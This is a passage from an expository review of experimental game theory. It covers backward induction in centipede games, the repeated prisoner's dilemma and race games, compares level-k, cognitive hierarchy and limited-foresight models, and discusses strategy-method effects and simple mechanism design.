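Better reasoning is only one possible cause. With three players, someone who passes gets another turn only if both of the others pass. If each of them passes half the time, the chance of another turn is 25%, compared with 50% in a two-player game. A selfish player therefore has more reason to take at once, even if she has never thought about the last node. Higher stakes can also make people less generous or more cautious, as in the two-player game. Each early take also gives the other players a reason to expect more early takes,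 so a group can approach the equilibrium by learning about one another.

### When better information leads to more passing

Danz, Huck and Jehiel (2016), in *Public Statistics and Private Experience*, studied what players learn about their opponents in a take-or-pass (centipede) game. Without public information, subjects seemed to rely on fairly detailed records of their own past games. When they also saw public statistics on how opponents had behaved, they used those statistics even if their own records were more precise, except when the stakes were very high. When the public statistics were more precise, they influenced play even at very high stakes, and fewer subjects ignored all the information they had. These subjects were learning what to expect from other people, which can make passing more or less attractive.

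Taking early makes such learning harder, because the game ends before the player can see whether her opponent would have passed later. A player who distrusts others may therefore never see evidence against her beliefs. Game theorists call a stable outcome of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone's beliefs fit what they have observed but may be wrong about unreached nodes.

Gamba and Regner (2019), in *Preferences-dependent Learning in the Centipede Game*, tested this idea over forty rounds of a growing-pot game in which being generous cost players little. A week earlier, they had used a questionnaire to sort subjects into those mainly concerned with their own payoffs and those more concerned with the total. Some subjects saw only the results of their own games, while others also saw statistics on what everyone in the opposite role had done in the previous round.

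When players chose their stopping points in advance and saw only their own results, the selfish subjects still took earlier than the others in the final rounds. They also underestimated how often opponents would pass at middle and late nodes. When subjects saw the public statistics, the selfish ones had fairly accurate beliefs and passed more, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. The selfish players had been too pessimistic about their opponents, but their early takes alone could be mistaken for backward induction.

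The statistics did not have this effect when players moved in turn, possibly because the statistics then covered only nodes that someone had reached. Gamba and Regner also cite an experiment by Maniadis (2012) in which the effect of such information depended on the payoffs. If opponents seldom pass, accurate information should encourage players to take sooner.

### How cooperation breaks down from the end

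In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When they play a known number of rounds, by backward induction, they should defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't lead the other player to cooperate later, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

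Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether experience moves people towards this answer. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five of them and ran a new one at New York University. Subjects in the new experiment played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds and were randomly re-paired for each game. The payoffs made cooperation fairly safe in some games and riskier in others.

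In the safer eight-round game, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% over the session, while last-round cooperation declined. The first defection initially came later on average, as if players were learning to ignore backward induction. Embrey and colleagues found that this average combined two changes.

At first, many players switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round as long as the other player does, then defects for the rest of the game. In games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players' choices fit such a strategy in the first game, but more than 75% did by the last game in all but one version. The stray early defections disappeared, so the average first defection came later even though players were not planning to cooperate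 for longer. Among pairs who both cooperated in round 1, the first defection moved earlier. Excluding defections in round 1, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

Players can produce this gradual shift toward earlier defection, which resembles backward induction, without following the whole argument. If opponents usually start to defect in round 7, the best reply is to start in round 6. Once enough people do that, the best reply is to start in round 5. Each player only has to defect one round earlier than she has seen others do. Embrey and colleagues modeled players who learn in roughly this way, updating their beliefs about opponents between games and sometimes making mistakes, and the model reproduced the main patterns in the data. The results therefore support learning about others as an explanation more than learning to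 reason backward, although some players may have understood the full argument.

Those who kept cooperating were not necessarily making a mistake either. In the safer eight-round game, the most profitable plan in the first game was to start defecting in round 7 or 8. By the end of the session, it was to start in round 5 or 6. In the riskier eight-round game, defecting from the start was the most profitable plan in both the first game and the last.

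Embrey and colleagues also tested whether people cooperate more in longer games because there are more steps to reason through. They compared two simple plans, defecting throughout and cooperating until the other player defects. In the safer four-round game, the second plan is better if the opponent has more than about a 42% chance of following it too. They set the payoffs in the riskier eight-round game so that this threshold was the same. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in both games, with no significant difference between them, so doubling the number of steps had no detectable effect when the threshold was the same.

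To see where further practice would lead, Embrey and colleagues simulated up to 1,000 games using the learning model they had fitted to each subject. In the safer eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after many games, though it was slowly declining. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. When they gave simulated players from the safer eight-round game the riskier payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. How fast cooperation broke down depended mainly on the payoffs, not on differences in how the players learned.

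## Which models predict where people stop reasoning?

Learning explains how people's play changes from one game to the next, but not how they play the first time. Most attempts to predict first-time play in sequential games use one of two families of models. In level-k models, players see the whole game but think too simply about their opponent. In limited-foresight models, players see only the next few moves. Both can predict the same play in a centipede game, so researchers need other games to distinguish them.

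### Seeing the whole game but underestimating the opponent

Level-k models sort players by how many steps they reason about one another. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best choice against a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player makes the best choice against a level-1 opponent, and so on. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, credit Rosemarie Nagel with the first laboratory experiment designed to study this kind of reasoning, in 1995. She used the guessing game that Bühren and Frank later gave to chess players. Random guesses average 50, so when the target is two-thirds of the average, a level-1 player guesses 33, close to the chess players' average, and a level-2 player guesses 22.

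In the four-move Caltech game, suppose that a level-0 player is equally likely to take or pass at every node. A level-1 first mover who reaches node 3 can take $1.60 or pass for an even chance of getting 80 cents or $6.40. Passing is worth $3.60 on average, so he passes. At node 1, he can take 40 cents or pass for an even chance of getting 20 cents or reaching node 3, which is worth $3.60 to him. Passing is worth $1.90 on average, so he passes again.

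A level-1 second mover takes at node 4 because taking gives her $3.20 and passing gives her $1.60. At node 2 she can take $0.80 or pass for an even chance of $0.40 or $3.20. She passes, because passing is worth $1.80 on average.

A level-2 first mover expects the second mover to take at node 4, so he takes at node 3. A level-3 second mover expects that and takes at node 2. A level-4 first mover expects the second mover to take at node 2, so he takes at node 1.

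| Level | First mover | Second mover | Where the game ends if both have this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always passes | Takes at node 4 | Node 4 |
| 2 | Takes at node 3 | Takes at node 4 | Node 3 |
| 3 | Takes at node 3 | Takes at node 2 | Node 2 |
| 4 | Takes at node 1 | Takes at node 2 | Node 1 |

Only a first mover at level 4 or above takes at once, and in the six-move version he must be at level 6. All the players in the table look ahead to the end of the game, calculate correctly and care only about money. Those who pass do so because they think their opponent reasons less than they do.

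Kawagoe and Takizawa report that nobody took at node 1 in the first round of the original experiment, in either version of the game. The most common ending was node 3 in the four-move game (38% of games) and node 5 in the six-move game (34%). The model predicts these endings when a first mover at level 2 or 3 meets a second mover at level 1 or 2.

Level-k reasoning may also explain behavior in the constant-sum game, where quantal response predicted too much taking at node 1. A level-1 first mover passes there because an even chance of $1.20 or $2.30 is worth $1.75, compared with $1.60 from taking. A level-1 second mover takes at node 2 because taking gives her $2.00, compared with the $1.71 she expects from passing. Players at level 2 or higher take at their first opportunity. In the first round of the American six-move game, most first movers passed and most second movers then took, but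 for level-k reasoning to explain this, nearly three-quarters of the first movers would have to be at level 0 or level 1.

### Seeing only the next few moves

In 1995, Philippe Jehiel proposed a model of limited foresight for games in which two players alternate moves indefinitely. Each player forecasts a fixed number of upcoming moves and chooses as if only those mattered. In a game that ends, the player must also assign a value to what happens after those moves, and the model's prediction depends on how she does this.

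One simple rule is to average the payoffs of all the endings still possible. Suppose both players in the four-move game follow this rule and can see their own decision and the next one.

1. At node 1, the first mover sees that the second mover could take 80 cents at node 2. The endings after that would give her $1.73 on average, so he expects her to pass. They would give him $2.93, so he passes.
2. At node 2, the second mover expects the first mover to pass at node 3, because the last two endings would give him an average of $3.60. They would give her $2.40, so she passes.
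3. At node 3, the first mover can see the end of the game. The second mover will take at node 4 and leave him 80 cents, so he takes $1.60.

Players who see two decisions end the game at node 3. Under the same rule, players who see only their own decision end it at node 4, those who see three end it at node 2, and those who see all four end it at node 1. Players who see *k* decisions therefore stop at the same node as a pair of level-*k* players, and this is also true in the six-move game. So we can't tell from where people stop in these games whether they fail to see the end or see it and expect their opponent to pass.

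Level-k players and players with limited foresight plan differently. A level-2 first mover knows at node 1 that he will take at node 3, while a first mover who sees only two decisions discovers this when he reaches node 3. Players in Mantovani's race game thought longest partway through the race, which fits limited foresight better than level-k reasoning.

Players may also see all the moves but lump some of them together. Iriberri and colleagues describe a 2005 model by Jehiel in which a player groups several of the opponent's decisions and forms a single expectation for all of them. Suppose the second mover always passes at node 2 and takes at node 4. If the first mover remembers only that she passes half the time, and so expects an even chance of a pass at each node, he will always pass, like a level-1 player. She is then right to pass at node 2 and take at node 4. More experience won't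 correct him, because his belief about her overall record is accurate.

### What a player learns from a surprising pass

Fixed levels are a problem when a player's move contradicts what the other player believes about his level. A level-5 second mover believes that the first mover is at level 4, and a level-4 first mover takes at node 1. If he passes, her belief must be wrong, but in the standard model she can't revise it. Aumann and his critics disagreed about a version of this puzzle.

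Schipper and Zhou propose a small fix in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023). After each move, a player assumes that her opponent has the highest level below her own that is consistent with his moves so far. The level-5 second mover would therefore conclude that the first mover is at level 3. She would expect him to take at node 3, so she would still take at node 2.

Lin and Palfrey start from the cognitive hierarchy, a different model in which a player believes that her opponents are a mixture of all the levels below her own. She knows how common those levels are relative to one another, but wrongly thinks that nobody else reasons as far as she does. In Lin and Palfrey's dynamic cognitive hierarchy, she updates her estimate of the opponent's level after every move. No move can rule out every level she considers possible, because a level-0 player might do anything.

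This updating can change what a player does. In the standard version of the model, levels follow a Poisson distribution whose only parameter is the average level in the population. If the average is 1.5, there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 first mover in the four-move game therefore starts by estimating a 40% chance that the second mover is at level 0. Level-1 second movers always pass at node 2 and level-0 players pass half the time, so after a pass he lowers that estimate to 25%. Only a level-0 player would pass at node 4, and only half the time, so he estimates a 12.5% chance of a pass there. He would need a chance of at least 1/7, or about 14%, to pass at node 3, so he takes. If he had kept his original estimate, he would have put the chance of a pass at node 4 at 20% and passed at node 3.

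With an average level of 1.5, the hierarchy also predicts that no strategic player takes before node 3. Even a very high-level second mover passes at node 2, because she knows that many people are at level 0 or 1 and thinks the first mover has at least a 44% chance of passing at node 3. Only level-0 players would then take at node 2, for a take rate of about 11%. The rate in the Caltech experiment was 38%, though some of the difference may come from learning, since the 38% covers all ten rounds.

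In models of limited foresight, a surprising pass can indicate how far ahead the opponent sees. In Rampal's version, which Lin and Palfrey summarize, players are uncertain about one another's foresight. A player always sees the same number of moves ahead, so she sees more of the ending as the game goes on. She may therefore change her mind because of what the opponent did or because she can now see further into the game.

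### Tests on first choices and on practiced players

In the published version of their study (2012), Kawagoe and Takizawa used first-round choices to compare level-k models with quantal response models, some of which included altruists. According to Iriberri and colleagues' summary, level-k fitted better when the pot grew, even against a quantal response model with altruists. Neither had an advantage when the total was fixed. The comparison didn't include models of limited foresight.

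Ho and Su extended the idea to repeated play in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (2013). In their model, players choose a level of reasoning, guess the levels others are using and improve those guesses between games. In the four-move game, for example, a level-2 first mover who repeatedly sees opponents take at node 2 would infer that they are at level 3, move up to level 4 and start taking at node 1. Ho and Su report that the model captures people's tendency in centipede games to depart further from backward induction when the game is longer ("limited induction") and to come closer to it with practice ("repetition unraveling"). The model also captured departures from backward induction in two bargaining experiments.

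In the model, play always converges to backward induction if people repeat the game often enough. This fits experiments in which players pass less often over time, but Nagel and Tang's subjects played a hundred rounds without coming close to backward induction. Play may converge more slowly than the model predicts, or players may see too little of their opponents' plans to keep moving to higher levels of reasoning.

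Race games are a more serious problem for level-k models. A level-1 player who can force a win should play perfectly, because making the winning move every time guarantees a win, while any other move gives a random opponent some chance to take over the winning position. Players at every higher level should also play perfectly. Yet very few second movers did in their first attempt at the Game of 21. Under a level-k model, the rest must be level 0 or have made random mistakes. Limited foresight predicts these errors directly, because someone who sees only the last few moves can't tell a good early total from a bad one.

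Rampal compared models using the choices from his box-of-items game. His own model, with limited foresight and uncertainty about the opponent's foresight, fitted better than Ho and Su's model or quantal response. He attributes the poor fit of Ho and Su's model to its assumption that players always use a winning strategy from a winning position, which many of his subjects didn't do. His model can also explain why practiced players gave up the sure win against beginners: they expected opponents with short foresight to make mistakes early.

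### Sixteen games designed to separate the models

Iriberri and colleagues wanted to classify individuals. The usual centipede games make this difficult because most models predict late taking in the original growing-pot game and early taking in the usual constant-sum game, so the researchers designed new games in which the models make different predictions. The full set had eight games with a growing total, two with a fixed total, two with a shrinking total and four in which the total rose and fell. All had six nodes.

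Some of these games reverse the usual relation between level and stopping point. In one growing-pot game, the first mover has little to gain from an early pass. First movers at levels 1 and 3 should take at once, but those at level 2 should wait until their third turn. In the experiment, 66% of first movers took at once. This result alone doesn't show that most people solved the game backward, because level-1 players would make the same choice.

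Each of 151 people at the University of the Basque Country kept one role and chose a stopping point in all sixteen games, without learning any results between games. Iriberri and colleagues estimated which mixture of types best explained everyone's choices. Each person had to fit one type across all the games, so a model couldn't gain support by explaining different people's choices in different games.

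The table gives two sets of estimates. The first assumes that all of a person's departures from their type are equally likely, while the second assumes that mistakes are rarer the more they reduce the person's payoff. "Optimists" choose the plan with the highest possible payoff, whatever the chance of getting it.

| Type | All mistakes equally likely | Costlier mistakes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 31% | 43% |
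| Level 2 | 21% | 8% |
| Level 3 | 11% | 6% |
| Quantal response | 27% | 29% |
| Equilibrium (always take) | 8% | 11% |
| Optimist | 3% | 3% |

In both versions, about 60% of people fit level-k reasoning and nearly 30% fit quantal response. The split among levels is much less certain, because the share at level 2 falls from 21% to 8% when the assumption about mistakes changes.

The types also describe people only roughly. Under the first set of estimates, someone classified as level 1 makes the level-1 choice about 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four plans. Someone classified as an equilibrium player makes the equilibrium choice about 77% of the time. By a simple count, equilibrium describes more people than the estimates suggest. Twenty-five people, or 17%, made the equilibrium choice in at least ten of the sixteen games and fitted equilibrium best, or equally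 well as a form of altruism or inequality aversion so weak that it predicts nearly the same choices. The estimates probably assign some of them to quantal response, because the choice that quantal response predicted as most likely was the equilibrium choice in about two-thirds of decisions.

Iriberri and colleagues also added McKelvey and Palfrey's altruist model. It accounted for about a tenth of people, mostly by reducing the shares assigned to levels 1 and 2. But the model fit these people's choices only if they believed that 68% of players were altruists, compared with the 5% that McKelvey and Palfrey had estimated.

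Limited foresight explained behavior poorly here. Iriberri and colleagues added players who consider only the next two, three or four nodes. Those who consider two or three behave much like level-1 and level-2 players, and a direct comparison of the two groups found no support for the limited-foresight players. Those who consider four almost always choose the equilibrium.

This result is compatible with Rampal's. A six-node centipede game fits on one screen, and subjects who had to choose one of four plans could hardly avoid seeing the last payoffs. Their main difficulty was predicting another person, whereas in a race game it is finding a winning move among many possible sequences. Each family of models does better in games where the limit it describes matters more.

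Even in games that suit level-k models, a person's level may not be a stable trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) estimated people's levels in two families of games. Levels were fairly consistent across games in one family but virtually uncorrelated across games in the other, where even the ranking of people from low to high was inconsistent. Direct measures of strategic intelligence generally didn't correlate with people's levels. Using someone's level in one game to predict their play in another is therefore risky.

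### Moving in turn or choosing in advance

Most centipede experiments use the direct response method, in which people choose only at nodes that play reaches. Researchers therefore learn little about people whose opponents stop early. The strategy method avoids this problem by having everyone submit a plan. In a six-node game, experimenters can ask subjects to choose one of four stopping points (counting "never") or to say whether they would take or pass at each of their three nodes, which allows eight plans.

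Standard theory predicts that players take immediately, however the experimenter collects their choices. The dynamic cognitive hierarchy model predicts that the method matters, because level-0 players choose at random among their available options. If they move in turn, they take at their first node half the time. If they choose one of four stopping points, they take at their first node only a quarter of the time. If they specify a choice at each of their three nodes, the rate returns to half, because four of the eight possible plans begin with a take.

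Players at higher levels respond to these changes. In the earlier four-move example, a level-2 first mover took at node 3 because he expected only a 12.5% chance of a pass at node 4. If both players choose stopping points in advance, a level-0 second mover has three plans, one of which is never to take. The chance of a pass at node 4 rises to 15.4%, above the 14% the level-2 first mover needs, so he now plans to pass at every node. Lin and Palfrey prove that in centipede games with a steadily growing total, people should take earlier when they move in turn than when they choose a stopping point in advance, whatever the mixture of levels.

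García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík had already run four centipede games using both methods, with different people playing under each method. According to Lin and Palfrey, play ended earlier under direct response in the three games where their model predicts an effect, and the method had no effect in the fourth, where the model predicts none.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, designed a new experiment to test the model. They estimated an average level of 1.25 from a pilot with 16 people in Taiwan, then chose six games, three where the model predicted a large effect and three where it predicted a small one. At Caltech and the University of California at Irvine, 192 people played all six games under all three methods. Participants weren't shown results between games, except when they moved in turn and saw how each game ended.

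The table gives the average node at which games ended, counting games in which nobody took as 7. To make the comparison fair, Hu and colleagues matched each person's advance plans with those of the opponent they had faced when moving in turn.

| Game | Predicted effect | Moving in turn | Choosing a stopping point | Choosing at every node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pass adds 50 points to both payoffs | Small | 4.60 | 4.91 | 4.31 |
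| Each pass adds 80 points to both payoffs | Large | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.49 |
| Pots double, larger pot 2.5 times the smaller | Small | 5.37 | 5.39 | 5.34 |
| Pots double, larger pot 4 times the smaller | Large | 4.65 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Fixed total, smaller share falls 60% per pass | Small | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| Fixed total, smaller share falls 20% per pass | Large | 1.92 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| All games | – | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.86 |

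On average, people stopped 0.14 nodes later when they chose a stopping point than under either of the other methods. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.044 compared with moving in turn and 0.025 compared with choosing at every node) and in the predicted direction. Practice might explain why people stopped earlier when moving in turn, because they always did that last, after twelve games. It can't explain the difference between the other two methods, because each came first in half of the sessions.

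The model predicted the size of the effect much less well. In the last game in the table, it predicted that the share of games already over would differ by as much as 46 percentage points between moving in turn and choosing a stopping point. The largest actual difference was 16 points, at the first node, where 37% of games ended when people moved in turn and 21% when they chose a stopping point. The effects also weren't larger in the games where the model had predicted large ones.

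Random mistakes can also make the methods give different results. Suppose a player thinks she has a one in ten chance of reaching the last node, where passing by mistake would cost her $1.60. When she plans in advance, that mistake costs only 16 cents on average, so she has little reason to be careful. If she is already at the node, it costs her the full $1.60. Quantal response therefore generally predicts that people take later when they plan in advance.

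Hu and colleagues compared three models: the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, quantal response equilibrium, and a combination in which players have cognitive-hierarchy beliefs and also make mistakes. The combination fitted best overall. It fitted far better than the hierarchy without mistakes but only modestly better than quantal response, and it had no significant advantage over quantal response when people chose at every node. When they later fitted the combined model to the pilot data, it predicted larger effects in the first and last games in the table than in the other four. In those two games, people who chose stopping points ended play 0.31 nodes later than when they moved in turn, compared with 0.06 nodes in the other four, though the difference between the two groups of games fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.057).

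Allowing for mistakes also changes the estimates of how far people reason. From the same choices, the estimated average level rose from 1.25 to 4.0 when the model allowed for mistakes. A model in which everyone responds perfectly to their beliefs can only explain erratic choices as low-level thinking. Estimates of how many steps people reason are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model assumes about mistakes.

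### How far to trust plans made in advance

Having players choose a stopping point seems to matter little in the classic growing-pot game. It delayed the average ending by only 0.05 nodes in the game where the pots double and the larger pot is four times the smaller, the same proportions as in the Caltech game. Nagel and Tang's subjects also chose stopping points, in a game with a similar ratio between the pots, but an effect this small can't explain why they so rarely planned to take early.

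The method matters more when the total is fixed and many people are close to taking at once. In the last game in the table, asking for stopping points would have led to about a fifth of plays ending in equilibrium, compared with more than a third if people had moved in turn. Iriberri and colleagues asked for stopping points in all sixteen games, so they may have understated how many people would take at once in ordinary play, particularly when the total didn't grow. But in the two standard games they included, their subjects behaved much like those in earlier experiments.

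Hu and colleagues cite a survey by Brandts and Charness (2011) of 29 comparisons across many kinds of games. Sixteen found no difference between the methods, four found one and nine had mixed results. Kawagoe and Takizawa found no difference in the two standard centipede games, but the same people played each game by one method and then immediately by the other, so they may have repeated their choices.

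Researchers who need complete plans can ask people to choose whether to take or pass at each of their nodes, instead of having them move in turn. In Hu's experiment, this produced 60% more decisions, and games ended at the same point on average. The two methods gave different results in one game, in which the smaller share falls by 60% with each pass. That game ended at the first node 79% of the time when people moved in turn, but 63% of the time when they chose at every node.

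## What should a model of strategic agents assume?

Predicting play in a sequential game requires two separate assumptions about how far each player can reason backward and how far she expects others to. A few experiments that changed only the opponent show how much the second assumption matters.

### When an expert should ignore the solution

In Rampal's nine-item game, "Avoid 9", a player who knows the solution can secure 200 units by moving second or gamble on 500 by moving first. The gamble is worthwhile only if the opponent makes a mistake more than a third of the time.

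The players who practiced among themselves learned to take the sure win. In their first round, 78% asked to move first, and by the twelfth only 3% did. The share who made a mistake as second mover fell from 36.5% in the first two rounds to 5.4% in the last two. Anyone who saw only the twelfth round would have concluded that these players use backward induction.

The practiced players then played against beginners. Rampal estimates from the first three rounds with mixed pairs that 31% of practiced players followed the risky plan of moving first against a beginner, compared with 5% against another practiced player. In the first two of these rounds, practiced players facing beginners averaged 216 units when they moved first and 194 when they moved second. After that, moving second earned more, and practiced players took the risk less often as the beginners learned. The most profitable choice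 changed within a few rounds, although the rules and the solution stayed the same.

Generosity can't explain the risky choices. In all 15 cases where an opponent's mistake gave a practiced first mover a winning position, the first mover won.

### Relying on one simple choice

Players may depart from the backward-induction solution even when it requires only one easy prediction. *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (Beard and Beil, 1994) tested a version of Rosenthal's million-dollar example. The first player could take 9.75 and leave the second player 3, or let the second player decide. The second player could then give the first player 10 and herself 5, or give the first player 3 and herself 4.75. A selfish second player would choose 5 over 4.75, which is also better for the first player, so the first player should let her decide.

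*Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment* (Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues, 2016) lists the results. The table's second column shows how sure a first player must be that the second player will choose the better outcome.

| Version | Confidence needed | First players who took the safe payoff | Second players who chose the better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96% | 66% | 83% |
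| Safe payoff of 9.00 | 86% | 65% | 100% |
| Safe payoff of 7.00 | 57% | 20% | 100% |
| Second player loses 2 by choosing badly, not 0.25 | 96% | 47% | 100% |
| Same, but she gets 6 if the first player plays safe | 96% | 86% | 100% |

In the basic version, the cautious players were right, since letting the second player decide paid about 8.80 on average, less than the safe payoff. When the safe payoff was 9.00, the cautious players gave up 1 each, because every second player who got to decide chose well. But they couldn't know that, and caution was sensible for anyone who thought more than one second player in seven might choose badly.

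First players also seem to have considered how much the second player would lose by choosing badly. They relied on her more when she would lose 2. In the last version, she gets at most 5 if the first player lets her decide, and 6 otherwise. Most first players kept the safe payoff in that version, perhaps because they expected her to resent being left worse off or didn't want to hurt her.

Some people may have played safe without thinking about the second player, rather than because they doubted that player would choose well. To separate the two, Hanaki and colleagues had some of their 200 subjects in Paris play with a computer, after telling them that it would always choose the better outcome. When the safe payoff was 9.75, subjects relied on the other player in 45% of choices with a person and 69% with the computer. When the safe payoff was 8.50 and a bad choice by the other player did less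 damage, the shares were close, at 73% and 77%.

Doubt about the other player therefore explains much of the caution in the riskier game. Human second players in that game chose well 92% of the time, just short of the 96% needed to make relying on them worthwhile. But doubt can't explain why subjects turned down a larger certain payoff from the computer in 23% to 31% of cases.

Subjects also took a test in which they completed abstract patterns. Those in the top third were about 43 percentage points more likely to rely on the computer than on a person. For those in the bottom third, the difference was only four points and could be due to chance. Test scores predicted who would choose correctly with the computer, but not who would rely on a person. Inferring ability from equilibrium play would therefore underestimate some of the best reasoners, who depart from equilibrium because they allow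 for other people's mistakes.

Such doubts don't matter everywhere, as Grehl and Tutić's deduction puzzle showed. A modeler can estimate where they will matter by calculating how sure a player must be of the next player's choice to rely on it. If the player must be 96% sure, even a low rate of mistakes changes the best decision.

### Rules that depend on long chains of reasoning

People who design auctions, voting procedures or matching systems can choose the rules of the game. Economists call these rules a mechanism, and designers want participants to produce a desired outcome by following their own interests. Some theoretical mechanisms can achieve almost any outcome, as long as participants can follow a long chain of reasoning.

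Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, tested two of them. Two players each choose *a* or *b*. Each earns 200 if they agree on *b*, 100 if they agree on *a* and nothing if they differ. The designer wants them to agree on *a*, the option they like less, so the designer splits the decision into ten stages, each worth a tenth of these amounts, and adds a fine of 50.

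In the sequential mechanism, the players alternate and see every earlier choice. The last player to choose *b* pays the fine. At the final choice, the second player can gain at most 20 from *b* but would pay the fine of 50, so she chooses *a*. The first player expects this and chooses *a* just before her, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, back to the first stage.

In the simultaneous mechanism, both players submit all ten choices at once, and whoever has the earliest *b* pays the fine, or both do if they tie. Starting with *b* is never worthwhile, because delaying it costs at most 20 and can save 50. Once both players know that neither will start with *b*, the same reasoning rules it out at the second stage, then the third, and so on. Game theorists call this iterated dominance.

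Business students at Penn State University played one of the two games for 14 paid rounds after three practice rounds, nearly always against a new opponent. The table shows how often both players chose *a* throughout, and how often players avoided the one choice that is worse whatever the opponent does.

| | Sequential | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Desired outcome, first paid round | 7% | 0% |
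| Desired outcome, last round | 18% | 30% |
| Desired outcome, all paid rounds | 10% | 15% |
| Avoided the clearly worse choice | 98% | 95% |

Nearly everyone took the first step of the argument, but few pairs took every step. Players typically chose *a* three or four times out of ten at first, and more often with practice. They did no better in the sequential version, though some theorists had expected it to be easier because the order of moves guides the reasoning. Most of the differences between the two versions were not statistically significant.

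Not all of the failures are failures of reasoning, because in this game, as in the growing-pot centipede, both players earn more if neither follows backward induction. In the sequential version, two players who always choose *b* earn 200 and 150, while two who follow the backward induction argument earn 100 each. Someone who understands the argument perfectly may still choose *b* for several stages if she expects her opponent to do so. The result is equally bad for the designer whether players misunderstand the argument or understand it and choose *b* anyway.

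### Rules that need little foresight

Designers can respond by choosing rules that don't require participants to reason far. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) starts with two auctions that are equivalent in theory. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. A bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to her in the sealed-bid auction, and by staying in until the price reaches that value in the ascending one.

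In a 1987 experiment that Li describes, the ascending auction produced the predicted price 76% of the time and the sealed-bid auction no more than 20%, even though subjects played 30 rounds and knew what the prize was worth to them. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction who wants to see why she shouldn't bid $50 for something worth $40 to her has to consider separately what happens if the highest other bid is below $40, between $40 and $50, or above $50. A bidder in an ascending auction only has to notice that she can't lose by staying in at $30 and can't gain by staying in above $40.

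Li proposed a general standard in 2017. A strategy is obviously dominant if, wherever a player might first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Rules are obviously strategy-proof if acting on one's true preferences is obviously dominant. The ascending auction meets this standard, but the sealed-bid auction doesn't.

Obvious dominance removes the need to predict other people, but it still lets a strategy depend on many of the player's own later moves. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win. The same is true of race games, yet few of the chess players Levitt and colleagues tested solved the harder of the two races from the start.

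*A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) therefore limits how many of their own future moves participants have to plan. A participant's next action must be at least as good as any alternative, whatever happens after her planned moves, including what she does herself. The table shows three versions of this standard.

| Standard | Own moves she must plan | Meets it | Fails it |
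|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously strategy-proof | This one and all later ones | Ascending auction; forced win in chess | Second-price sealed-bid auction |
| One-step simple | This one and the next | Ascending auction | Forced win in chess many moves away |
| Strongly obviously strategy-proof | Only this one | Buying at a posted price | Most ascending auctions |

A bidder in an ascending auction who values the item at $40 can stay in at $10, planning to drop out at the next price. At worst she leaves with nothing, which is what she would get by leaving now. She can stay in until the price reaches $40 by making the same short plan at each price. A chess player can't rely on such short plans, because she may still lose after a good move if she plays badly later.

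Simpler rules achieve less. A posted price, unlike an ascending auction, doesn't ensure that the item goes to the person who values it most. Designers of matching systems often want a stable result, in which no two participants would both prefer each other to the partners they got. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), rules that guarantee stability are in general not obviously strategy-proof for either side. Li also notes that a designer may profit from confusing unsophisticated participants with complicated rules.

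The standards also don't guarantee better results. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had pairs of students divide 20 units. Each student had an ideal amount and earned less the further their share was from it. Under the direct rules, both students reported an ideal amount at the same time, and a formula determined the division. Under the one-step-simple rules, the division started at ten units each and moved one unit at a time until someone stopped it.

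Pairs reached the intended division 49% of the time with the direct rules and 44% with the one-step-simple ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The simpler rules did make each decision easier. Students acted on their true preferences at 68% of individual decisions, compared with 35% of reports under the direct rules. But reaching the intended division could take as many as seven correct decisions. Someone who gets each decision right 90% of the time gets seven in a row right only 48% of the time. The direct rules were also more forgiving, because many pairs of untruthful reports led to the right division anyway. (The sessions with the one-step-simple rules took place four years after the others, so the subjects may have differed too.)

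A third set of rules worked much better, with pairs reaching the intended division 74% of the time. Students again reported an ideal amount, but they could see their partner's tentative report and the resulting payoffs before their own report became final, so they didn't have to imagine what the partner might do. A designer may therefore gain more by showing participants the consequences of their choices than by dividing one decision into many easy ones.

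### When to assume full backward induction

Backward induction is most reasonable to assume in short games, but the number of moves alone doesn't show whether the assumption will hold. Most people solved the two-player version of *King of the Hill*, but few newcomers solved the three-player version. Beard and Beil's game has only two moves, yet most first players took the safe payoff when relying on the other player could gain them little and lose them a lot. Backward induction predicts best when players lose little by being somewhat wrong about one another.

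It is safer to assume backward induction when all the players have been trained in the game being modeled. Rampal's practiced players followed the solution almost perfectly against each other, but that wouldn't reliably predict how they would play against beginners. Trained bargainers, similarly, made higher offers when untrained people were involved. Experience in a related game also helps less than it seems to, since players who had learned one race game often failed at the next. Nagel and Tang's subjects didn't get close to the equilibrium even after a hundred rounds of the centipede game.

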